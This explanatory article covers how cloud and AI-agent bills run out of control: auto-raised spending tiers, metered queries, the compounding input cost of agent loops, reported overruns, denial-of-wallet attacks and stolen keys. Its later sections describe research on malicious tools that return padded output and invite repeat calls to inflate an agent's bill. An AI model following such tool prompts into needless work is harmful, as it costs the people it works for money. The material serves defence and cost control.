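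The developer Isuru Fonseka was on the $250 tier when unauthorised use led to charges of about $17,000 within minutes. The tier's limit should have stopped the spending at about $250. But Johnson reports that Google could raise the limit to as much as $100,000 without asking, once an account was more than a month old and had spent $1,000 in total. Google reimbursed Fonseka and Danan after the story appeared, but said it would keep the automatic upgrades.

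Another customer, Davies, started on the second tier, with its $2,000 limit. An attacker found an old application he had published, and Google charged his card A$10,000 and then another A$15,000. Google had moved the account to a higher tier without notifying him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget*.

An attack may help an account qualify for the top tier. Suppose an account is a year old and has paid Google $800 in total. If an attacker runs up $250 and Google charges the card, the total passes $1,000 and the account meets the tier's conditions. Google says upgrades usually take effect within 10 minutes.

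Google says the upgrades are meant to give growing customers the extra capacity they need. In *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, it says it wants to make higher quotas easier to get for users with a strong payment history, and to provide them as soon as those users qualify.

Customers can suffer when the limit stays low. In the forum thread *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a customer who had spent nearly $2,000 was still on the first tier. When the account reached $250 for the month, Google cut off its access to Gemini and the customer's product stopped working.

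Still, a good payment history shows that a customer pays its bills, not that a customer who has spent $50 a month on maps wants to be able to spend $20,000 on generated video. Google could keep the upgrades for customers who need them and ask everyone else first, as it did in 2025.

The account's lifetime spending on Google Cloud is therefore a better guide than the tier's limit to the most that a Gemini request could cost, because that spending shows which tier the account already qualifies for. Customers can also set their own cap on each project, and that cap does not rise with the tier.

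### What the law says about renewals

The legal rules on subscriptions that a company did not want mostly concern what lawyers call a negative option. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as any sales term that treats a customer's silence as consent to a charge. Automatic renewal is the usual example.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. The FTC had not published a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations*, 2025).

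The decision restored the FTC's original 1973 rule. According to Subscription Insider, that rule covers only arrangements like book clubs, in which the seller announces each shipment and charges for it unless the customer declines. It does not cover an ordinary cloud subscription that renews each year.

The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026 with a request for public comments, due by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). Mondaq's *I'm Not Dead Yet* describes the request as only the start of a process that takes years, so a new rule is probably years away.

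Other American laws still apply. The main federal one is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010, which requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a negative option clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC sued Amazon under ROSCA, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

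States and cities have their own rules. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required sellers to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

In the European Union, consumers who buy online can generally withdraw from the purchase within 14 days, and sellers must make clear on the order button that clicking it commits the buyer to pay. Since June 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites.

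Most of these rules give little protection to a company whose agent has bought a cloud service. The EU's right of withdrawal protects only people buying for purposes outside their trade or profession, and California's automatic renewal law covers only purchases for personal, family or household use. ROSCA refers to "consumers" without defining the word. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some other work, and its now-defunct 2024 rule would have covered sales to businesses.

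The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets business customers switch cloud providers on no more than two months' notice. But a fixed-term contract, such as a three-year commitment, may still impose a fee for leaving early.

The law is partly unsettled on whether an AI agent's consent is binding. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. A company that gives an agent its credentials and a stored payment method will therefore probably struggle to argue that there was no contract.

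It is less clear whether an agent can give the "express informed consent" that ROSCA requires. The seller could argue that the agent had access to the terms and acted for the customer. The customer could reply that even if someone approved the call, no person saw the price or renewal date, because the prompt showed only an operation name. Neither E-SIGN nor ROSCA directly addresses this question, since Congress passed both long before today's AI agents existed. An approver should therefore assume an approved purchase will bind the company, and read the terms of sale before allowing it.

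## Recognising calls priced by use, and agents that repeat them

A metered call leaves nothing running after it finishes. Its unit price is usually public, but the approver doesn't know how many units it will use. Two requests that differ by a single word can differ in cost a thousandfold. Agents make the total harder to estimate because they usually make such a call more than once.

### A query priced by the data it reads

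BigQuery is Google Cloud's service for analysing large tables of data. Customers write queries in SQL, the usual language for databases, and by default they pay for the amount of data each query reads. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* lists a rate of $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes), with the first tebibyte each month free. Suppose an agent proposes one of these two queries:

`SELECT * FROM sales.orders LIMIT 10`

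`SELECT * FROM sales.events LIMIT 10`

Each query returns ten rows. If the orders table holds 10 gibibytes and the events table holds 10 tebibytes, the first query costs about 6 cents and the second $62.50, once the account has used its free tebibyte. Neither query's text shows the size of the table.

`LIMIT 10` caps the number of rows BigQuery returns, but may not reduce the number it reads. According to Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs*, the limit may lower the charge on a clustered table, where BigQuery keeps rows with similar values together in blocks and can stop reading once it has enough blocks to answer. On any other table, the customer pays for all the data in the selected columns. The query doesn't show whether the table is clustered.

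The asterisk matters more because it selects every column, and BigQuery charges only for the columns a query uses. If the events table had a hundred columns of equal size, a query that named one of them would cost about 63 cents. An agent that only needs to see what the table looks like can use BigQuery's free preview function, called `tabledata.list` in the API, instead of a query.

Google Cloud warns that cancelling a running query can cost as much as letting it finish, so withdrawing approval may not save any money. A dry run lets the approver see how much data the query would process before it runs.

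Repeating a query is sometimes free. Google Cloud doesn't charge for queries that return an error, or for results that BigQuery retrieves from its cache of earlier results. An agent that sends the same query twice may therefore pay only once. But an agent investigating a puzzling result will probably change the query each time, and each new version reads the data again.

According to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*, a project can query up to 200 tebibytes a day by default, with no separate limit for each user. An agent could run the $62.50 query twenty times before reaching that limit, at a cost of $1,250. Doing so every day for a month would cost about $37,500.

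Some companies instead reserve BigQuery processing capacity and pay for the time they hold it. They pay no per-byte charge for the same query, although it may make the service add capacity. The approver needs to know which arrangement the account uses before calculating the cost.

### Images and video

Providers generally charge for generated images by the picture and for generated video by the second, with higher rates for better models or higher resolution. Prompt length has little effect on the price, so an approver should check the settings for the number, length and quality of outputs.

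Video requests with identical prompt text can differ greatly in cost. Four eight-second clips total 32 seconds of video, so they cost eight times as much as one four-second clip at the same per-second rate. If a script requests those four clips for each of 125 products, it generates 4,000 seconds of video, a thousand times as much as the single four-second clip.

Discarded results cost money too. An agent that checks each clip and generates it again when something looks wrong pays for every attempt.

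### An answer of unknown length

Language model providers charge separately for input (the text sent to the model) and output (the text the model writes). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the prices of the company's most powerful generally available model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Nobody knows how long the output will be until the model has finished writing. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, gives the maximum as 128,000 tokens. An answer of 100 tokens would cost $0.004, and one of the maximum length would cost $5.12. "Is this contract still in force?" and "Rewrite this contract in plain English" are about the same length, but the second could need a hundred times as much output. Customers also pay for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so the visible answer may be only part of the output they pay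 for.

The choice of model affects both the price per token and the number of tokens used. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a standard set of tests on many models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that Fable wrote 275 million tokens to complete the tests at its highest setting, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Fable's output cost about $11,000. At the median price of $10 per million tokens, output of the median length would have cost $728.

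A few characters in the request can account for such differences, and can also change the speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token.

The input can also be much longer than the user's message, because the agent's software sends its instructions, the earlier conversation and a definition of each tool the model may use. Anthropic counts tool definitions as input tokens, and it charges extra for some tools that run on its servers, such as a fee for each web search. Fable accepts up to a million tokens of input, so even a request where the user only typed "continue" could cost $8 at the standard rate, before any charge for output.

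### Why fifty steps cost more than fifty times one step

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between calls, so the agent's software sends the whole conversation again each time. When the model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Each result is therefore part of the input to every later call.

Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, and T the number that each step adds. To keep the sum simple, T covers the tool's result and also the model's short request for the tool. The input grows like this:

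- Call 1 sends P.
- Call 2 sends P + T.
- Call 3 sends P + 2T.
- Call N sends P + (N − 1)T.

Over N calls, the software sends the starting prompt N times. It also sends 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) lots of T, which add up to N(N − 1)/2. The total is:

cumulative input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2·T

Suppose the starting prompt has 5,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000, and the agent makes 50 calls:

50 × 5,000 + 1,225 × 2,000 = 2,700,000 tokens

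The fifty calls used 2.7 million tokens, which cost $21.60 at Fable's input price. This is almost eight times the estimate from pricing each call alone. At 5,000 tokens for the prompt and 2,000 for one tool result, fifty calls would use 350,000 tokens and cost $2.80.

The gap widens as the task gets longer, because the second part of the formula grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. An agent that makes 100 calls instead of 50 costs nearly four times as much to run. When an agent is "about halfway through", an approver can therefore expect most of the spending to be still to come.

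Providers reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from Fable's cache, one fortieth of the ordinary input price. The 50-call run contains only 103,000 tokens of new text, which cost $0.82 at the ordinary price. The other 2,597,000 tokens are repeats, which cost $0.52 to read from the cache, so input for the whole run costs $1.34.

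This figure excludes Anthropic's separate price for writing text to the cache. Even if writing cost twice the ordinary input price, the run would cost only about $2.17. The table compares longer and shorter runs in the same way, again using Fable's input prices and excluding any extra charge for cache writing.

| Calls | Cumulative input | Each call priced alone | Actual cost, no caching | Actual cost, all repeats cached |
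|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 tokens | $0.56 | $1.12 | $0.21 |
| 50 | 2.7 million | $2.80 | $21.60 | $1.34 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | $5.60 | $83.20 | $3.66 |
| 200 | 40.8 million | $11.20 | $326.40 | $11.30 |

Caching makes the repeated text cheap, but the agent still sends more of it with each call. Going from 100 calls to 200 triples the cost even in the last column.

The discount also depends on timing. Anthropic offers caches that last five minutes or an hour, according to Franzen, and the shorter one may expire while an agent waits for approval. If the approver took ten minutes over each of the 50 calls, the five-minute cache would expire every time, and the input would cost at least $21.60 instead of about $1.34. When a person has to approve many steps, the longer cache may be worth its higher price. Approving several steps at once would also help. A change near the start of the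 conversation, such as an updated time in the instructions, has the same effect as an expired cache, because the new call no longer begins with the same text.

Output costs are simpler to work out because the customer pays the output price for each token only once. At 500 tokens a call, 50 calls produce 25,000 output tokens, which cost $1. With good caching, that is nearly as much as all the input costs.

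One very long tool result can push the cost above the estimate. Suppose the agent opens a file of 100,000 tokens at step 10 of 50. The software sends that file again with each of the next 40 calls, which adds 4 million tokens. That adds $32 without caching, or about $1.58 with it. Attackers can drive up the bill this way by making a tool return far more text than the task needs.

Many agents replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the input doesn't keep growing, although writing the summary is also a metered call. Splitting the work among several agents can also reduce input. Five agents that make 10 calls each, starting from the same 5,000-token prompt, use 700,000 input tokens in total, compared with 2.7 million for one agent that makes all 50 calls. But if each of the five does the whole job, they use 13.5 million, which costs $108 without caching.

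### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets*, a 2026 paper by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan, collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which software built on language models overran its budget or used far more tokens than expected. The incidents come from public bug reports for 21 projects, mostly frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code for building agents.

Khan began with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and kept those with either a setting for budgets, costs or token limits, or a bug report with runaway spending in its title. Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of the 167 candidates, Khan catalogued the 110 that gave a loss or a multiplied token count, described a specific cause, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem.

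The 63 confirmed incidents are the entries in which a user reported an overrun with symptoms others could reproduce. Most of the other 47 entries are maintainers' admissions that their framework had no working budget control, or users' requests for one.

The amounts are mostly modest. In the most expensive incident, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because a fault kept repeating the step that summarises long conversations. In another project, a component meant to monitor the agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call.

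Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, including those that are not confirmed incidents:

| Cause | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that the software hides or misreports | 22 | 9 |
| Conversations or prompts that keep growing | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control, or a broken one | 12 | 6 |
| Agents that delegate to other agents | 11 | 6 |
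| Provider settings that the framework silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops are the largest group. They begin when a call fails or returns something the agent can't use, and the software tries again without a firm limit. A language model's provider charges for a finished answer even if the agent rejects it for being in the wrong format. Retries can also multiply across layers of software. If the agent, its framework and the provider's code library each try three times, one persistent fault can lead to 27 requests. When the agent adds each error message to the conversation, later attempts cost more than earlier ones.

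A second person classified the entries without seeing the original answers. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.837 for a basic label that marked each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. It was 0.44 for the eight causes, so another reader might well find retry loops as common as hidden costs. The figure of 63 is less certain than the 0.837 suggests, because it comes from a separate classification that this test did not cover.

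The catalogue is good evidence that the same failures recur in projects by different teams. It can't show how often agents overspend, since Khan chose the projects partly because they had reported such failures, and nobody counted the runs that went as planned. It also omits commercial products that keep their bug reports private, such as the code editor Cursor. The number of entries rises from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but people also built and used many more agents in that time, and Khan does not treat the rise as a sign that the problem is worsening.

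To check whether the original search had picked out a few unusually careless projects, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects without first filtering for cost problems. Twelve had similar reports, which makes that less likely. But a project counted if it had even one such report, and most users of those projects may never have had an unexpected bill. Only one person classified these reports, often from the title and the first comment.

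### Amazon's author-matching project

The largest reported overrun of this kind was at Amazon. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*, the Financial Times broke the story on 30 July 2026, citing several people familiar with the matter. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the cases came up at an internal meeting.

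The most expensive project used Anthropic's Claude to match author details with product listings in Amazon's store. It cost $1.8 million, 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for about five months. The deployment then failed. Headlines, including TechRadar's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude*, wrongly described this record matching as coding.

The $1.8 million is the project's total cost, including the budgeted amount. An overrun of 860% implies a budget of about $187,500, so Amazon spent about $1.6 million more than planned. If it spent the money evenly over five months, the project cost about $12,000 a day and used up its budget in about 16 days, and the overspending went unnoticed for the remaining four months or so.

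None of these reports explains what drove up the cost, so the case can't be counted as a retry loop. The software may have repeated calls, sent too much text with each one, or worked through more listings than anyone had planned for. Still, an approver would have learned little about the total cost from a single call. If each match had cost one cent, $1.8 million would have paid for 180 million matches.

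Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* (2026) lists two smaller overruns, of $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system to speed up deliveries. Amazon replied that these were small, isolated examples and did not reflect how its teams use AI. The amounts are small for a company with quarterly revenue above $181 billion. A smaller company could not have absorbed five months of spending at that rate as easily, though it might have noticed the spending sooner.

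Constantin argues that cost controls sold by Amazon's own cloud business would have caught the problem, and names batch pricing, caching, prompt routing and cheaper models. These all lower the price of a call and might have made the project much cheaper, but none would have alerted anyone that the project had passed its budget on day 16.

### What approving one call allows

An approver shown a single author match would have been right to think it cheap, but permission for one cheap call often also covers running it in a loop. In Claude Code, "yes, without asking again" covers the repeats. In Visual Studio Code, someone who permanently allows commands beginning with `bq query`, which runs BigQuery queries, has approved both the 6-cent query and the $62.50 one.

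Asking about every call doesn't fully solve this, because an approver who has allowed 39 similar requests will probably allow the next one. In the 50-call example, the first call sends 5,000 tokens and the fortieth sends 83,000, yet the two approval requests may look the same.

It is more useful to price the whole loop before it starts:

largest cost = unit price × largest quantity per call × largest number of calls

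For the agent's own calls to a language model, the approver should use the cumulative formula instead, since the quantity grows at each step. With either formula, the approver has to know what will end the loop. For "Summarise each of these 400 files", the approver can multiply by 400 and add an allowance for retries. The tests may never pass, so "Keep going until the tests pass" has no maximum number of calls unless someone sets one.

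Suppose an agent investigating a fall in sales asks to query the 10-tebibyte events table. Standing permission would let it spend up to $1,250 a day under BigQuery's default quota. The approver could instead allow ten queries that name the columns they need, each with BigQuery's maximum-bytes-billed setting at 100 gibibytes. Those ten queries would cost at most $6.10 in total, and BigQuery would reject any query estimated to read more than 100 gibibytes, without charging for it.

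## How attackers run up a victim's bill

Most of the overruns described so far were accidents, but attackers can also cause them. In a denial of wallet attack, the attacker harms the victim by running up charges for resources on the victim's account. The money goes to the provider, not the attacker, who may want to hurt a competitor or use the resources for free.

Attackers can run up a victim's bill by sending traffic to a service the victim has made public, stealing the victim's credentials, or controlling a tool the victim's agent already uses. Approvers have some influence over all three, because agents ask to publish services, create keys and connect to tools.

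### From denial of service to denial of wallet

In a denial-of-service attack, an attacker sends a website so many requests that it can't respond to its real visitors. When the requests come from many machines at once, the attack is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

In 2008, the security architect Christofer Hoff described a cloud version of the denial-of-service attack, in which the victim pays for the extra traffic. *Cloud Attack* (Cohen, 2009) credits him with its name, "economic denial of sustainability" (EDoS). The attacker aims to make the cloud so expensive that the victim can't afford to keep using it. *Abusing Public Third-Party Services for EDoS Attacks* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2016) showed that attackers could do this very cheaply by using other companies' public services to amplify their traffic.

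By then, cloud providers had begun to sell serverless functions. The customer uploads a small program, and the provider runs it whenever a request arrives and charges for the time it takes. AWS introduced its version in 2014, followed by Microsoft in 2016 and Google in 2017.

"Denial of wallet" began as a name for attacks on serverless functions. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), who knew of no earlier academic analysis, defined it in *Denial of Wallet* as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances. Researchers have since extended the term to attacks on AI agents, whose owners also pay by use.

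### Why automatic scaling turns a flood into a bill

Suppose a company rents one server at a fixed hourly price, and the server can answer 100 requests a second. If an attacker sends 1,000 a second, most visitors will see an error message, but the company will pay the same for the server.

With automatic scaling, the provider runs more copies of the program as more requests arrive. If an attack raises traffic tenfold, to 1,000 requests a second, the provider runs about ten times as many copies and the company pays about ten times as much. The website keeps working, so the company may not notice the attack until it sees the bill.

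A limit on scaling stops the bill from growing, but the attack can then take the service offline again. Kelly and colleagues note that time limits and request limits can also turn a denial of wallet back into a denial of service. The owner of a public service therefore has to decide how much to spend on keeping it online during an attack, and an agent that sets the maximum size of an Auto Scaling group makes that decision for the owner.

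### What a simulated attack would cost

To estimate the damage, Kelly and colleagues tested a common use of serverless functions, shrinking an uploaded photo to a thumbnail. On AWS, the function took about a quarter of a second for an image 540 pixels across and almost ten seconds for one 8,640 pixels across. The person uploading the photo therefore has some control over the price.

They then calculated the cost of a function that runs for 2.95 seconds, about as long as a photo from an iPhone X would need. They assumed that an attacker controls 1,000 machines and that each sends 2,000 requests an hour:

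1,000 machines × 2,000 requests × 720 hours = 1.44 billion requests a month

The victim would pay about $40,000 a month, or between $400,000 and $500,000 over a year. Google's prices produced the highest bill and Microsoft's the lowest. Each request costs less than 0.003 cents, so the harm comes entirely from the number of requests.

These figures come from a price calculator, not real bills, and assume that the attack continues for a whole month or year without anyone stopping it. In a separate test on their own computers, the researchers used one machine to flood an unprotected function for an hour, triggering more than 130,000 runs. At the thumbnail function's price, those runs would have cost less than $4. The researchers concluded that a serious attack would need many machines.

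### How little is known about real attacks

In 2021, Kelly and colleagues found no public record of a denial-of-wallet attack. Dorsett, Mann and colleagues (2025) still had little evidence to review in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures*. Their search returned about 95 results, but only ten were peer-reviewed studies with enough technical detail to include.

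The review suggests that the shortage exists because some companies don't recognise an attack when they see the bill, and others keep quiet to protect their reputation. Researchers therefore rely heavily on artificial traffic to develop systems that detect attacks. Reported accuracies for several systems range from about 96% to 99%, but the review warns that artificial data can't fully reproduce the variety of real traffic. The systems may therefore do worse on a real website.

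Dorsett and colleagues also surveyed security and network professionals in Australia. All of them knew about DDoS attacks, but only 13.6% were familiar with denial of wallet, and none could say whether their organisation had ever been a victim. The survey was probably small, since 13.6% matches three people out of 22. Still, it suggests that the lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

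The review gives one real bill as an example of what an attacker could do, an accidental charge of $1,300 in a day for Amazon's S3 storage service.

### Strangers' requests to an empty bucket

S3 stores files in containers called buckets. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) describes how the software engineer Maciej Pocwierz created a bucket to try out an idea for a client and uploaded a few test files. When he later checked the billing page to make sure he was still within the free allowance, he found a bill of $1,300 for nearly 100 million requests to store files, all made in a single day.

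AWS doesn't log such requests by default, so Pocwierz had to turn on logging to see where they came from. Thousands were arriving from other AWS accounts and from outside AWS. The default settings of a popular open-source program happened to contain the name of his bucket, so other people's copies were trying to save their backups there.

AWS refused the requests but still charged Pocwierz for them. Willison (2024) reports in *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* that the price was $5 per million requests, whether or not AWS accepted them, which comes to about $500 for 100 million. AWS also charged extra for redirecting the half that had first gone to a different region, which may explain some of the difference between $500 and the actual bill.

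Nobody had attacked Pocwierz, but Willison pointed out that anyone who knew a bucket's name could have run up the same bill deliberately. Even a setting that charges the sender for requests did not apply to refused ones.

AWS refunded the money as an exception and then changed its rules. On 13 May 2024, AWS announced in *Amazon S3 will no longer charge for several HTTP error codes* (2024) that it would stop charging for refused requests from outside the owner's account or organisation. The change covered every region by 19 August, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024).

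Strangers can still cost the owner money if the bucket is public. AWS's *Billing for Amazon S3 error responses* explains that owners generally pay for successful requests and for client errors that aren't on a list of exceptions. So when an agent asks to make a bucket public, the approver should consider how much data strangers could download, as well as whether the files are confidential.

The exemption also doesn't cover refused requests from the owner's own account. An agent that keeps retrying an S3 request it has no permission to make will add to the bill, although at $5 per million requests it would have to retry for a very long time before the charge mattered.

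### A $104,500 bill for a free website

Netlify, a company that hosts websites, billed one of its users $104,500 in February 2024. The user had a simple site on a free plan. *Bye, bye, Netlify*, a blog post by another customer, quotes the user's explanation that visitors had downloaded 190 terabytes in four days. Netlify lists a price of $55 for each 100 gigabytes above the allowance on some of its older plans, which matches the bill:

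190,000 gigabytes ÷ 100 × $55 = $104,500

According to the forum thread *Netlify billing horror story*, the user said Netlify's support team had offered to reduce the bill to $5,000. After the story spread online, Netlify's chief executive wrote that the user would not have to pay anything. The chief executive explained that the company's policy was to keep free sites online during unusual traffic that didn't look like an attack, and to forgive the bills afterwards.

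After investigating, Netlify concluded that sustained downloading of an mp3 file over several days had caused the traffic. It had at first thought the cause was a DDoS attack.

The cause of a traffic spike matters because providers may charge differently for attacks than for popularity. When the user alex101 asked about this in *Clarification on DDoS Attack Fees and Protections 100k+ charge*, a Netlify employee replied that the company always waives charges caused by DDoS attacks. But Netlify had changed its mind about what caused the $104,500 bill, so customers can't predict how it will classify a spike. Support's first offer also left the recipient of that bill owing $5,000.

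In September 2025, Netlify (2025) introduced credit-based plans for new accounts. It presented them as a way to make prices more predictable, and they may be unrelated to the earlier bill. Free accounts get 300 credits a month, and Netlify pauses all of a customer's sites when the credits run out. Existing customers could stay on their old plans, including the Starter plan, which still charges $55 per 100 gigabytes. On that plan, the same downloads could still produce a bill of about $104,500.

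Pausing protects the customer's money, but it also lets enough traffic to one site take all the others offline. Netlify says it also pauses sites on paid credit plans unless the customer has turned on automatic recharging. An agent told to get a paused site working again might well propose turning on recharging. The approver should first find out what used up the credits, because recharging during an attack would pay for more of the attack traffic.

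### Stolen keys and the resale of model access

An attacker with stolen credentials can call the provider directly, without going through a public website, and choose the most expensive services the credentials allow.

InfoQ reported that attackers took access keys from a three-person agency's server and used them to call Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to AI models. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, but the attackers ran up $14,000 in one day.

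The agency had reused existing keys for an experimental chatbot. It planned to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected to spend less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that required customers to turn on models before using them, so anyone with the keys could call every model.

A similar theft in February 2026 cost far more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, a company of three developers in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on Gemini. Within 48 hours, a thief used its account to generate $82,314.44 worth of text and images, nearly 7,000 times the $12 or so the company would normally have spent in that time.

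The details of the theft come from a Reddit post by one of the developers. A Google representative had indicated that the company would probably have to pay, which the developer said would bankrupt it. It isn't clear from the post how the thief got the key. Some readers guessed that the cause was the problem with old Google Maps keys described earlier.

Thieves have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. To make money this way, they have to launch servers and keep them running for several days without the owner noticing. Spending $14,000 in a day on mining would take almost eleven of the eight-GPU servers that Holori lists at $55.04 an hour, and the owner might notice that many new servers.

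Model access is easier to sell because customers already want to buy it. InfoQ explains that a thief can resell model calls immediately, without running any servers. Buyers get the same model whoever pays for it, and the thief has almost no costs, so almost any price brings a profit. If a thief sold $14,000 worth of calls at a quarter of the official price, the sale would bring in $3,500, and the victim would still owe the full $14,000. Nobody has established whether the thieves in these two cases resold the access or used it themselves.

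Creating a key is usually free, but an approver should treat it as permission for anyone who obtains the key to spend money. The approver should ask where the agent will store the key and, if the key would work with every model, which model the task needs.

### A malicious tool that an agent already uses

An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools can run up the owner's bill without stealing anything. For example, the owner may have connected the agent to another company's MCP server, which someone later broke into. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much such a server could cost the owner just by changing what it returns.

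The attack speeds up the growth in input described in the previous section:

1. The agent calls the tool as part of an ordinary task.
2. The tool returns far more text than the task needs, with a plausible reason to call again.
3. The agent's software adds the text to the conversation, and the model's provider charges for it again with every later call.
4. The model calls the tool again and receives more text, which the software also keeps.

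A malicious tool can run up a bill without returning anything false or forbidden. A genuine search tool with many pages of results can also return long answers and suggest further calls, so neither behaviour proves that a tool is malicious.

Asking for approval before every call may not reveal the attack either, because the approver sees only what the agent is about to send, while the cost depends on what the tool sends back.

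### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six model families. Some sessions used an ordinary tool, and the others used one of six versions of the attack. Each version was designed to enlarge the input, make the model write more, or make the agent call more tools. Each session began with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens.

For each session, the researchers divided the total input across all calls by the input of the first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, in a session with Mistral Large. The table compares these ratios for ordinary sessions and attacks. The simplest attack returned the same kind of padded answer each time. The last column covers the four attacks the researchers tried on every model family.

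| Model family | Ordinary sessions, median | Ordinary sessions, highest | Simplest attack, median | Four attacks, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 208.7 | 5,778.3 | 11,116.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 37.8 | 106.7 | 402.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 133.2 | 39.8 | 2,436.5 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 26.4 | 4,336.6 | 14,293.4 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55.1 | 59.3 | 3,599.8 | 5,750.2 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 833.9 | 1,460.5 |

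These ratios make the attacks seem more expensive than they are, because a session that starts with a very short input can reach a high ratio at little cost. If the first call sent 50 tokens, 14,293 times as many would be about 715,000 tokens, which would cost $5.72 at Claude Fable's input price. Even the ordinary 50-call run in the previous section, which began with a 5,000-token prompt, has a ratio of 540.

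The models also responded very differently. On Llama 3.3, the simplest attack had a lower median than ordinary use because all nine sessions with that attack ended within two turns. Across the models, attacks tended to produce higher ratios when the agent kept going longer.

In a smaller set of tests, the researchers compared attacks with ordinary sessions that used the same number of turns and tool calls. The attacks cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much. This suggests that a malicious tool raises the bill mainly by drawing the agent into work that the task didn't require.

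### From a few dollars to a large bill

The researchers could calculate a cost for 78 sessions, because the others used models with no listed price. The 69 attack sessions cost an average of $0.82 each, and the most expensive cost $3.40. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025.

Nine sessions are too few to show what ordinary use costs, and their tasks were short. The 50-call run in the previous section would cost $21.60 with Fable if nothing were cached, more than six times as much as the worst attack. An approver therefore can't identify an attack from a session's price alone. Comparing the session with earlier ones that did the same job is more useful.

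An owner might ignore an 82-cent charge for one session, but the attack affects every session that uses the tool. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 such sessions a day. At the average costs in the study, 30 days of use would cost about $420 ordinarily and about $24,600 under attack.

Most of the models in the main tests were old by the time the paper appeared. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Qwen-3 from 2025. Newer models may be better at recognising a pointless request for another call, but they can also work on a task for much longer, which gives a malicious tool more opportunities. The results show that the attack can work, but they don't reliably estimate its cost with a current model.

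### Keeping, deleting or summarising earlier results

An obvious defense is to remove old tool results from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 144 further sessions, using models from the providers Groq and Mistral. In some sessions the software kept every result in full. In others it deleted earlier results or replaced them with short summaries of the facts. It wrote the summaries by fixed rules, without paying for another model call.

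The researchers measured the cost on tasks where the tool kept adding unnecessary text. They also used tasks that the agent could complete only by remembering earlier results:

| Treatment of earlier results | Extra cost of keeping them in full instead, Groq | Extra cost of keeping them in full instead, Mistral | Tasks completed that needed earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | – | – | At least 10 of 12 with each provider |
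| Deleted | 22.3% | 35.9% | 2 of 12 with each provider |
| Summarised | 21.2% | 30.0% | 11 of 12 with Groq, 10 of 12 with Mistral |

Deleting earlier results saved money, but the agent then failed most of the tasks that depended on them. Summarizing them saved almost as much, and the agent finished nearly all the tasks. An owner who deletes old results could also pay for the same work twice if the agent has to call the tool again to recover something it needs.

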